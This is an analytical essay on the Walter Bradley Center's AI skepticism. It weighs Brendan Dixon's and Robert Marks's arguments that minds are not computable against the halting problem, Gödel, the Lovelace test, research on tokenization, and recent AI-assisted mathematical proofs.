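# Brendan Dixon's AI skepticism and the Walter Bradley Center's case that minds are not computable

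## The Walter Bradley Center and Dixon's place in it

Brendan Dixon is a software architect who writes essays on the limits of artificial intelligence. He is a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, a program of the Discovery Institute in Seattle, and his essays appear in the center's online magazine, Mind Matters News. The Discovery Institute is best known for intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause best explains certain features of life and the universe. Courts and scientific bodies have concluded that intelligent design is not science. The center focuses on the difference between human and machine intelligence, which its director believes is permanent.

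The institute launched the center on July 11, 2018, under the direction of Robert J. Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University. According to *About the Center*, its mission is to explore the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism." Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ in kind, not just in degree, from animals and machines. The phrase still appeared in late 2025 in the magazine's appeal for donations beneath Dixon's essays.

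The center holds that people already know they are not machines but come to believe otherwise through "faulty thinking." Much of its program is practical: education that keeps workers ahead of automation, healthy digital habits, and technology for poor countries. The center also wants to explore business opportunities in the "nonalgorithmic aspects of human creativity," and adds that computers are incapable of anything nonalgorithmic. An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output, as long division turns two numbers into a quotient. Everything a digital computer does is done by running algorithms, so the claim about computers is uncontroversial. The claim that human creativity is partly nonalgorithmic is disputed, and Marks has written a book defending it. The center treats the matter as settled in its mission statement. This is relevant when reading anything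 it publishes, though an argument can be sound even if its author was sure of the conclusion beforehand.

### Dembski's launch remarks

William Dembski, a mathematician, philosopher and leading intelligent design theorist, wrote the speech for the launch. His mother was dying that week, so Marks read it out. Dembski posted the full text as *Launch of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, and the magazine ran an edited version as *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*. He explained why the center's work is important, what impact it is likely to have, and why it bears Walter Bradley's name.

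He argued that the work is important because much of the academic world has come to see human beings as unexceptional and even obsolete. He blamed "computational reductionism," roughly the idea that thinking is nothing more than computing, and traced it to materialism, the view that everything, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. A materialist can suppose that some physical system other than a brain might have a mind, which partly explains why the center opposes materialism. But many materialists doubt that a digital computer could have a mind.

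In his main argument, Dembski reviewed AI's successes as of 2018 (chess, Go, *Jeopardy*, Google's search engine, Facebook's filtering) and found that each was a specially adapted solution to one narrow problem. He argued that engineers were building a library of such solutions, but that a general intelligence would also need a "master algorithm" to match the right tool to any situation. He said the field had made "zero headway" on that. He quoted Descartes, who wrote in the seventeenth century that reason is a universal instrument, while a machine needs a special adaptation for every action.

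The premise about narrow tools was fair in 2018 but is no longer true. A single large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a contract, debug a program and prove a theorem without anyone having written a separate algorithm for each task.

Dembski's second, more ambitious argument does not depend on the date. He cited the "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, along with related work by himself and Marks, to argue that a universal problem solver cannot exist. Wolpert and Macready proved, roughly, that no search method does better than any other, including blind guessing, when results are averaged over every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern. The problems people care about do, and a method could do well on all of them while doing badly on the patternless ones. The theorems also apply to any search procedure,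 whether a machine or a person carries it out. If they ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would rule it out in people too, unless people solve problems by some means that is not an algorithm. Dembski believes people do ("what algorithms can't do, humans can"), but this does not follow from the theorems. He needs a separate argument that minds are not computable, which Marks has tried to supply.

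Dembski also hedged in his speech on whether a master algorithm is possible. He first said that universal problem solvers do not exist, but then said of the master algorithm, "I'm not saying it's impossible," only that there was no evidence of progress. He did not choose between these two very different positions.

In the center's founding speech, he was modest about its likely impact. He said it would not be enough to win arguments with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that machines will overtake us, or Nick Bostrom, the philosopher of superintelligence. The center would have to help people live well alongside machines, through work on digital wellness, education, appropriate technologies and entrepreneurship. He gave the example of the touchscreen that takes orders at McDonald's, which he saw as evidence that the job had required little human intelligence rather than as a triumph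 of AI. He worried that "we'll lower our humanity to the level of machines," and argued that people should have more challenging work and the education to do it.

The last point was a tribute to Walter Bradley, a materials engineer who specialized in polymers and taught at Texas A&M and Baylor. The intelligent design movement prizes *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), a book he co-wrote on the obstacles to life arising by chance chemistry. He also helped organize a trip on which students and faculty built a bridge in Africa, and he set up coconut farmers in a business that turned husks into fiber for car interiors. Dembski praised him for "standing against the materialist currents of our age."

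### Robert Marks

Marks spent decades working on neural networks, the technology he criticizes. A neural network is a web of simple numerical units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the network's outputs fit the examples it receives. Marks was charter president of the Neural Networks Council of the IEEE, the world's largest professional society of engineers, and editor-in-chief of its journal on neural networks. He also co-wrote *Neural Smithing*, a book on training neural networks. Before Baylor, he taught at the University of Washington.

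In an interview on the Beatrice Institute's Christian podcast (*Transcript for Episode 47*), Marks recalled that neural networks were once unfashionable. In the 1960s, artificial intelligence meant rule-based programs, and researchers such as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT wanted to turn experts' knowledge into code. A rival camp, which included Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell and Bernard Widrow at Stanford, wanted networks that learn. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* set neural networks back by about a decade. When the field revived, Marks and others in the IEEE leadership agreed by email to call it "computational intelligence" to distinguish it from rule-based AI. Neural networks have since become the dominant approach, and all large language models are built on them.

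Marks knows how these systems learn, and his record in neural networks is a credential on that subject. It counts for less on whether a mind could be a computation. That question belongs to computability theory and philosophy, and experts in neural networks disagree about it as much as anyone.

Marks met Dembski at Baylor in about 2003, in a group for apologetics, the reasoned defense of Christian belief. They found they agreed about evolution and about what computer programs can and cannot create, and began to publish together. Marks's later books include *Non-Computable You*, his case for the limits of AI, and *The Case for Killer Robots*. He also edits *BIO-Complexity*, a journal of the intelligent design movement, according to *Robert J. Marks*, his profile at the technology conference COSM.

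### Brendan Dixon

Dixon comes from industry. According to the biography printed under his essays, including Mind Matters' *The Chatbots’ Most Dangerous Correlations* (2025), he first worked on AI in the 1980s at IBM, where he built an expert system to help diagnose software problems. He was later a principal engineer and development manager at companies including Microsoft and Amazon, and at numerous start-ups, working mostly on other kinds of software. The biography does not mention his work at the Biologic Institute, an intelligent design research group.

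Expert systems are the commercial form of rule-based AI. Engineers interview people who are good at a task, try to extract the rules they follow, and encode them in a program. Dixon wrote of his own attempt, "We failed. Miserably" (*What Chatbots Have Achieved, and What They Haven’t — and Can’t*, Mind Matters, 2024). Experts often do not know what they know until they need to use it, so asking them for rules does not work.

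In the same essay, Dixon credits large language models with largely solving this problem, which had defeated him at IBM, but he does not think that makes them creative. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. According to *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a paper of advice for chatbot users, the model learns from a large body of writing how probable each next word is, given the words so far. It then picks a word in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it produces a stop marker. (In practice the unit is a token, which may be a word or part of one.) Nobody has to interview an expert, because the text already contains traces of expertise.

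Dixon has been connected with the magazine almost since its launch. *There is no universal moral machine* (Mind Matters, October 2018) quoted him on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which MIT researchers asked 2.3 million people whom a self-driving car should kill or spare. Dixon had taken part in 2016. He became one of the fellows the editors ask for comment, on subjects from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to the poker program Pluribus. Mind Matters reported his objection that a program that searches to the end of a game will be of no use to a self-driving car, since there is "no 'end of the game' for nearly all decisions we make."

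His own essays of 2019 and 2020 were mostly about particular uses of AI: self-driving vehicles, medical imaging, and the moderation of online content. Events at the time gave some support to skepticism about the vehicles. Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company, was selling off its assets in March 2020, as Steve Crowe reported in *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (2020). That same month Dixon returned to the MIT experiment in *The "Moral Machine" Is Bad News for AI Ethics* (2020), published by Mind Matters. The essay's subheading rules out handing any moral decisions to machines, a broader claim than that a particular product does not work.

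Dixon's larger claims came to the front in October 2025, when the magazine ran his four-part review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. The first part, *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious* (2025), gives a short history of the field and summarizes their case. The second, *Fearing the Terminator* (2025), explains how text models train on tokens and concludes that they hold correlations and no meaning. *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025) argues that no machine will have a mind, and *The Real Threat AI Poses to Us Is Created by Widespread Abuse* (2025) discusses the harm people already do with AI. His essay on chatbots' correlations followed in December 2025 and describes how prompts can push a model to behave in ways its developers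 did not intend. Mind Matters' list of his essays had nothing newer as of June 2026.

### Oversold, uncomprehending, mindless

Three claims run through all this writing, often within a single paragraph, and it matters a good deal which of them an argument supports:

- Current AI is oversold.
- AI lacks understanding.
- No machine could ever have a mind.

Anyone can check whether AI is oversold by comparing what a company advertised with what its system does, and the answer may change with the next release. Dembski's "zero headway" was a claim of this sort, and it no longer holds.

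Understanding is harder to test because people mean different things by it. Experiments on AI systems bear directly on understanding if it means using a concept correctly in unfamiliar situations. But if it means a felt grasp of what the words are about, a system's answers can neither prove nor fully disprove it.

The claim that minds are not computable covers every machine that anyone will ever build, so a list of present failures cannot establish it. Establishing it requires an argument from mathematics or philosophy. Even if the claim is true, a machine with no inner life could still do everything its makers advertise, or do a great deal of damage.

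Dixon's December 2025 essay shows how these claims can be separated. In it, he calls himself something of a fan of Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Marcus thinks that language models are oversold and lack understanding, but he expects that people will someday build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, by some other route. Dixon agrees with him about the models but disagrees about the future, saying so only in a parenthesis ("though I disagree") and giving no reason. A reader could accept everything the two agree on without having any view on whether minds are computable. In the review, Dixon grants for the sake of argument that the models capture meaning but still denies that they could have minds, so he evidently sees that the two questions are distinct.

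Marks briefly draws a similar distinction in the podcast interview. He says AI "will never achieve" sentience, creativity and understanding, but he says only that it does not have common sense "so far." His example is a Winograd schema, "I can't cut down that tree with this axe because it's too small." A person sees at once that the axe is too small, but he said a computer would struggle. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, which refutes what he said at the time about computers and common sense. It does not refute his claim about what AI will never achieve, which he bases on a theorem of Alan Turing's from the 1930s and on what he thinks follows from it about people.

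## Marks's argument that minds are not computable

Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, makes the case at book length, but it comes down to three steps:

1. Computers can only run algorithms.
2. Some human traits, including feeling, creativity and understanding, are not algorithmic.
3. Therefore no computer will ever have those traits.

Marks treats "non-algorithmic" and "non-computable" as synonyms, and he allows algorithms to include random events, such as dice rolls in Monopoly. The claim about computers is uncontroversial, so the argument depends on what he says about people.

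Marks argues that you could describe the chemistry of lemon juice and the mechanics of biting a lemon to a man born without taste or smell, but you could never give him the taste. He infers that you cannot write software that gives it to a computer either. His other example is his own broken wrist. It hurt a lot when an emergency-room doctor pulled on his hand and arm to realign the bones. He had heard beforehand that it would, but hearing about the pain was nothing like feeling it. Philosophers call such felt qualities qualia, and Marks concludes that they "are not computable."

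A program can still imitate feeling. Marks says he could easily write one that declares "I love you!" and draws a smiley face. He calls this mimicry and holds that AI may mimic a human trait but will never duplicate it, so a better imitation never counts as evidence against him. He accuses people who expect future software to duplicate such traits of believing in a "Software of the Gaps." Those who expect consciousness to emerge from sufficiently complex code remind him of a boy digging through a pile of manure because there must be a pony in there somewhere. This comparison gives no reason why consciousness could arise in a brain and not in anything else.

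Marks has not softened his position since, writing in a January lecture proposal to an IEEE society that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding" (Marks, 2026). He compared this limit to the impossibility of perpetual motion and of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge. The second comparison sets a high standard, because mathematicians can state exactly what trisecting an angle is and have proved that those tools cannot do it in general. The nearest thing Marks has to such a proof is Turing's theorem on the halting problem.

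### The halting problem

Some programs stop and some run forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, which will happen. Running the program and waiting does not settle it, because a program that has run for a year might stop five seconds later. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The proof takes only a few lines:

- Suppose someone has written a program, Oracle, that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program would stop.
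- Use Oracle to build another program, Contrary. Given the text of a program P, Contrary runs Oracle to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input. If the report is "stops," Contrary loops forever. If the report is "runs forever," Contrary stops.
- Now give Contrary its own text. If it stops, Oracle must have reported that it runs forever. If it runs forever, Oracle must have reported that it stops. Oracle is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

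Marks spends much of a chapter on what a working Oracle would be good for. It could settle any conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, and one of his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Its usual statement requires advanced mathematics, but in 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent that uses little more than arithmetic. For a whole number n, let σ(n) be the sum of its divisors, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n from 1 upward,

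σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ)

When n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. The right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds.

A student could write a program that tries one n after another and stops at the first violation. That program runs forever exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and for over 160 years nobody knew whether it would. The problem was still open when Marks wrote his book. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof shows that the student's program will never stop. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification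 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it with his own computer checks, as he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

This does not mean that a machine has solved the halting problem, which would require one method that works for every program. Turing proved that no such method exists, but a correct answer about a particular program is trivial to produce. If one program just prints "stops" and another just prints "runs forever," one of them is right, even if nobody knows which.

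Settling one case also doesn't show that people can do things algorithms can't, and it wouldn't even if Alpöge had found the proof alone. A very simple algorithm would have found it eventually by generating every possible Lean text, shortest first, and running the checker on each. That might take far longer than the age of the universe, but computability theory puts no limit on how long an algorithm can run.

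Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops. To prove from this theorem that minds are not computable, Marks would have to show that people can do so, and there is no sign that they can. He uses the theorem more loosely, to show that some things are beyond algorithms, and suggests that feeling and creativity are among them. The theorem gives no reason to think they are, though they might be.

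### What the lemon shows

In Turing's sense, "computable" describes functions. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) gives the usual definition, that a function is computable if a step-by-step procedure yields the correct output for any given input. The taste of a lemon has no inputs or outputs, so it is non-computable only in the sense that the term doesn't apply to it.

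You can describe tasting as a function that takes lemon juice as input and gives a wince and the word "sour" as output. But a computer might well compute that function, and Marks would call the result mimicry.

The case of the man who cannot taste shows that describing an experience does not give anyone the experience, but no description supplies the thing it describes. A complete description of a kidney does not filter blood, and nobody infers from this that kidneys do something no algorithm could calculate. The man cannot taste because his body lacks some working part. If surgeons could repair it, he would presumably taste the lemon without anyone having to describe the taste to him.

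Marks could still be right that computers will never feel anything. A simulated kidney doesn't clean any blood, so perhaps a simulated brain has no experiences. Whether running the right computation is enough for experience is an open question that computability theory does not answer.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, thinks human-level AI is probably achievable, with a possible exception for qualia. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) imagines a computer with a pressure sensor wired to its processor. When the user hits it, its friendly manner turns curt. When the user logs in the next day, it says, "You hit me yesterday. That hurt!" Engineers could have built this with the technology of the time. Rapaport leaves it to the reader to decide whether the computer felt pain. He suggests that qualia may depend on what a mind is physically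 made of, and that even if they are computable we may never know, because nobody can check what anyone else feels.

Even if Marks is right about feeling, a machine that feels nothing could still do skilled work. Yet he claims in his book that AI will never replace attorneys, physicians and design engineers. The same claim appears in the 2026 proposal, with a similar list.

Marks's argument about understanding has the same limit. He takes it from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by matching symbols, without knowing a word of the language. The man's answers are good, so Searle grants that rules can produce the right answers and denies only that anyone in the room understands them.

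### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Marks's case would be stronger if he could name something specific that people can do and no algorithm can. The physicist Roger Penrose thought he had found such an ability. Marks says that Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) influenced him greatly and that his own arguments echo it. The philosopher John Lucas published an earlier version of Penrose's argument in 1961.

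The argument starts from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. Formal rules are consistent if they never prove both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. He constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "these rules do not prove G." If the rules did prove G, then G would be false. So if the rules prove only true statements, they do not prove G, and G is true. A computer that proves theorems follows formal rules, so there is a G that it cannot prove. But we have just seen that G is true, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that a human mathematician is not a machine of this kind.

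The standard rebuttal is that we have seen only that G is true if the rules are consistent, which a machine can prove too. To conclude that G is true, someone has to know that the rules are consistent. Gödel also proved that consistent rules of this kind cannot be used to prove their own consistency. Nobody has shown that people could prove it either, for rules complicated enough to match everything a mathematician can do. Rapaport adds that a second computer could prove the first one's G. He reports that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

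People are also not very good at spotting inconsistency, and Marks gives a famous example. Mathematicians reasoned about sets in a way that seemed obviously fine until Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it doesn't. Marks concludes that our "naïve intuition about sets cannot be trusted." This is a problem for an argument that relies on mathematicians' ability to see that their rules are consistent.

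Penrose at least offered the right kind of argument. Rapaport points out that computability is a mathematical and logical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument could establish that some part of thinking is not computable. Failing to find a program for it does not prove that none exists. The same objection applies to a smaller argument in Marks's book, that the scientific method is not an algorithm because nobody can code the instruction "form a hypothesis" as it stands. The instruction is vague, which shows that nobody has spelled out how scientists form hypotheses, but it may still be possible to do so.

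Rapaport's point does not show that minds are computable, and he does not claim that it does. He admits that "cognition" is too loose a word for a formal proof, and he treats its computability as a working hypothesis. Even Winston Ewert, who wrote a book with Marks and Dembski, regards the mind as an algorithm.

Marks's argument might still hold if Penrose is right that the brain uses physical processes that no algorithm can simulate. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are sympathetic to the idea that life and mind go beyond computation, but they write that nobody has proved that undecidable processes exist in nature. The existing proofs of undecidability are about mathematical models of physics, and each relies on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision, that the physical world may not contain.

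The two do take the unpredictability of radioactive decay as evidence of something non-computable. This does little to support Marks's argument, because he counts procedures with random steps as algorithms. And if brains did run on non-computable physics, engineers might someday build a machine that used the same physics. Marks's argument would not apply to that machine, because it would not be a computer in Turing's sense.

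### The Lovelace test

Creativity is the trait for which Marks comes closest to offering a test. He writes that, properly defined, AI is "no more creative than a pencil," because the programmer deserves the credit for whatever a program produces. He also writes that creativity is non-algorithmic by definition. That definition implies that no computer is creative, but it leaves open whether people are.

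The test takes its name from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that a planned mechanical computer could originate nothing and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. Marks thinks surprise is too easy, and prefers a test by Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer, and two colleagues. According to the definition given by Marks, in *Machines with Minds?*, a program passes if it meets three conditions:

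- It produces some output.
- The output comes from a process the program can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.
- The program's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it.

Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that astonished experts. He also applies it to his own work for the Office of Naval Research. He and Ben Thompson of Penn State had a program search for rules that would keep a swarm of "dweebs" alive as long as possible in a room with "bullies" that hunted them. The researchers were surprised to see the dweebs take turns sacrificing themselves, with one leading the bullies around in circles while the rest huddled in a corner. Marks says both programs fail the test because each did what its makers had built it to do. He says AlphaGo would have passed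 if it had beaten all challengers at Parcheesi without training for it, or talked trash to Lee.

But Marks's test differs from Bringsjord's. Bringsjord requires that the designer be unable to explain the output, while Marks requires an output that falls outside what the programmers built the system to do. Today's language models seem to be good candidates for passing Marks's test. They can explain the rules of Go and trash-talk the opponent, and nobody wrote code for either. Marks could answer that they were trained on text that includes plenty of both. But if that counts as what they were built to do, so would anything a system ever does, and no system could pass.

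Bringsjord's version has a different problem, which is that "explain" could mean two things. If it means tracing in practice how the system arrived at its output, trained networks may already pass, since even Dixon admits that engineers cannot trace a model's outputs. If it means showing that the output follows in principle from the program and its inputs, no computer can pass, because, as Marks observes, a programmer with unlimited time could carry out any program with pencil and paper.

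On the second reading, a person might fail the test too. If a brain is a physical system, its outputs follow from its earlier states and its inputs, perhaps with some randomness. Someone with enough time and information could in principle trace them as well. Marks would reply that the mind is more than the brain. He may have other grounds for believing that, but he cannot then use the test as evidence for it.

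### The mathematics of 2026

The two readings of the Lovelace test can give opposite results for the Riemann proof. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Anyone can inspect the proof's steps, which explain why the theorem is true, but the Lovelace test is about how Claude came up with them. If nobody can trace that through the network, Claude's share of the work passes on the practical reading, provided the process is repeatable. On the in-principle reading, it fails however deep the mathematics is, just as a shopping list would, so that reading does not measure creativity.

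Marks has a good reply available. He wrote in 2022 that all mathematical proofs are algorithmic, and that creative work in mathematics and science typically ends up in algorithmic form, so a machine that produces a proof has done nothing he called impossible. He could say the creativity came from the people who chose the problem, steered the work and built the system. Alpöge did steer, and so did the mathematician Carlo Pagano when he guided a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026).

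This works less well for other results. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it. People built the system and gave it the problem, but a professor who gives a student a problem does not usually get the credit for solving it.

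OpenAI's work on multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, poses an even harder problem for Marks, who wrote that humans create new algorithms and that algorithms cannot be creative. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that established how fast the number of steps must grow as the matrices get larger. Many researchers had expected a different answer. The result relies on a new, faster multiplication algorithm, which outside researchers have since re-proved.

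The reply also undercuts Marks's evidence about people. To show that people are creative, he tells stories of "flashes of genius," several of them about mathematicians. Carl Friedrich Gauss suddenly solved a problem and could not say what had led him to the answer. Penrose had the root of an idea about singularities while waiting to cross a street. These stories show that people often do not know where their ideas come from, as we would expect if an unconscious algorithm produced them. It is also hard to see why Gauss's proofs would be evidence of creativity if Claude's are not.

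Marks made one testable prediction, that AI could not reproduce creative flashes like those of Gauss "without first being given the answers in a batch of solutions." Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to give Claude. Marks can still say that Claude had no flash because it felt nothing. He may be right, but then a machine can do this kind of mathematics without a flash.

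## Dixon's arguments about meaning, minds and misuse

Marks argues from a theorem that covers every computer, while Dixon mostly starts from how engineers build today's language models, so different evidence is relevant to his case. Most of it comes from people who were responding to someone else or studying language models without this debate in mind.

### Meaningless tokens

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Mind Matters, Dixon considers three ways to feed text to a neural network. Engineers could use whole words, but then "word" and "words" would count as separate items, and the network would need a lot more data to connect them. They could use single characters, but he says that would take "more data than humanity has ever produced." So they compromise on tokens of three or four characters. His example is the word "therapist," which might become "thera" and "pist,"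 pieces that mean nothing on their own. He concludes that a model can learn only which pieces go together, and that gathering meaning from them is "impossible, by definition."

This doesn't follow. The individual letters and sounds of "therapist" don't mean anything either, yet people understand the word when they read or hear it. Many tokens are also whole words, because the usual method of choosing tokens keeps common words intact. If meaningless pieces were the obstacle, a model might understand "table" but not "therapist," which Dixon doesn't believe.

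A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates a long list of numbers for every token. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied words that are split into several tokens, such as "unhappiness," which may become "un," "h" and "appiness." They took the numbers for the last token, inserted them into a new prompt for repeating a word, and checked whether the model produced the whole word. With numbers from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, it did so 64 percent of the time. For about 23 percent of the words, no layer's numbers worked.

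Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how a model combines the pieces of a split word. They split "poor" into "po" and "or," and "error" into "err" and "or." Llama 2 reconstructed "poor" well and "error" badly. When they copied the output of one early component from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model produced a representation close to "poor." They found the same two-stage process in twelve models. It sometimes fails. Given "advance" and "d," the model continued as if the "d" began a new word. They needed the intact word for comparison, so they used only words that are normally a single token. Their results therefore bear less directly on words that are always split.

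A model that receives "thera" and "pist" therefore probably builds a representation of "therapist." Whether that representation is about therapists is a separate question that doesn't depend on how the word is split into tokens.

Dixon's prediction about characters was wrong. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on raw bytes, which in English means roughly one letter at a time. This did not require more text than humanity has produced. The byte models read about as much text as the token-based models of the same size they were compared with. They did better on standard language tasks, and scored over 99 percent on a test of manipulating the letters in words, where the token-based models scored between 70 and 81 percent. The byte models had some help, including learned representations for short runs of bytes, and they used more computation. Token-based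 models still perform better for a fixed computing budget.

### Better arguments that models lack meaning

Dixon's conclusion could be right even though his argument for it fails. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window," which could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what the speaker intended. They argue that the meaning of every expression depends on intentions in this way, that language models have no such intentions, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless. The argument would apply equally to a model trained on whole words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say words, too, are just sounds or marks with "no significance on their own," which contradicts Dixon's premise that words, unlike tokens, carry meaning.

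*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that there is a gap between language and the world. On this view, models learn patterns in what people have written about the world, and a human reader has to turn the string "Paris is the capital of France" into a claim about Paris.

The textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three replies to skeptics:

- Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives a prime number or a quark, and text contains the relations that give such words their meaning.
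- Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writing it learned from, much as people can talk about Aristotle without having met him.
- Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the question by studying what models represent, and not by thought experiment alone.

In a 2022 poll of researchers in the field, about half said a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

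Dixon was once closer to the first of these views. In 2024 he wrote in Mind Matters that training "captures the semantics of words," and explained that you can take the numbers for "king," subtract "male," add "female" and get "queen." A year later he called the same sort of relation a mere correlation. He may have changed his mind, but he doesn't say why he no longer thinks such relations capture semantics.

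Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models produce no meaning because they lack the relevant intentions. Their argument is better than Dixon's, but he can't easily use it. He reasons that models have no mind because they have no meaning. Intentions are part of what people mean by a mind, so combining the two arguments would assume what he set out to prove.

### Egnor and Shallit on computation

Another contributor to the magazine, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, makes a broader claim than Dixon's. He argues that every thought is about something, while computation "always lacks meaning in itself." The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit called this a classic blunder. In *Yet More Unsubstantiated Claims by Egnor*, Shallit (2020) pointed out that a program can sum the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and return π²/6, an answer that plainly means something. He also asked how weather forecasts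 could be so accurate if the computations behind them had no meaning.

In *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn't know how computers work*, Egnor replied that people supply all of that meaning. Shakespeare and the reader understand *Hamlet*, but the paper and ink don't. People chose what weather data to collect, wrote the program and read the forecast. When a helicopter pilot sees stones spelling "SOS" on a beach, the stones are a message only if somebody put them there.

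Shallit and Egnor are partly arguing about different things. Shallit shows that computations can track the world, which Egnor doesn't deny. Egnor asks whether they could be about anything without a person to interpret them, and accurate forecasts don't settle that. But his answer relies on the principle that patterns in nature "never have meaning unless caused by a mind." If a brain is a pattern in nature, human thought faces the same problem. Egnor avoids this because he thinks abstract thought is immaterial, but a reader who doesn't share that belief has little reason to accept the principle.

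One of his examples is also out of date. He wrote that a computer can't tell whether "lie" means recline or tell a falsehood unless programmers write rules for different contexts. Language models learn the difference from text, without anyone writing a rule for "lie." People wrote that text, as Egnor could point out, but children also learn the word from other people.

In July 2025 Shallit published a list of six habits that annoy him in critics of AI, in a post about an online course by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington. He complains that critics say a machine isn't "really" thinking without explaining the difference, or say it is "just" some mechanical process. They also drop a test of intelligence once a machine passes it, use words like "understand" without offering a test, compare AI only with the most competent people, and name some quality it lacks without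 showing that thinking requires it.

Dixon does several of these things. He writes that models contain only "this is near that" correlations, and he never says how anyone could tell whether a system had captured meaning. But Shallit's warnings don't refute Dixon's arguments. "Just" is sometimes the right word, and pain exists even though no one has a definitive test for it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers the "just" argument more specifically. It compares AI companies to evolution and says that the brain, too, learns largely by prediction, though you aren't aware of calculating probabilities when you judge where a tiger will pounce. If that is right, knowing how a system learned isn't enough to tell whether it thinks.

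### Emergence, panpsychism and wanting

Dixon was already writing that "no one is home" in 2020. In *All AI's Are Psychopaths*, published that year in Mind Matters, he described an MIT experiment on a simple virtual world of moving objects. A neural network correctly answered about 90 percent of questions about features such as an object's color, but only 10 percent of questions about cause and effect. He predicted that gaps would remain as long as machines lacked minds. This prediction is risky for him because it ties having a mind to performance. Whenever such a gap closes, he has to say either that the machine has acquired a bit of a mind or that the gap had some other cause.

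In a more ambitious 2025 argument, Dixon promised to show that even on a materialist view, "it is not possible for a machine to develop a mind." He considered two materialist accounts, emergence and panpsychism.

Dixon says emergence is "generally known as epiphenomenalism," but these are different views. Emergence is the view that a brain has a mind though no single neuron does, much as water is liquid though no single molecule is. Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experiences but experiences never cause anything. Many people who think minds emerge from brains also think that pain makes you pull your hand away, which epiphenomenalists deny. Dixon adds in Mind Matters that on this view "we are not truly conscious," which epiphenomenalists also deny, and that the Big Bang fixed all our actions in advance, which is determinism. His objections to those views do not refute emergence.

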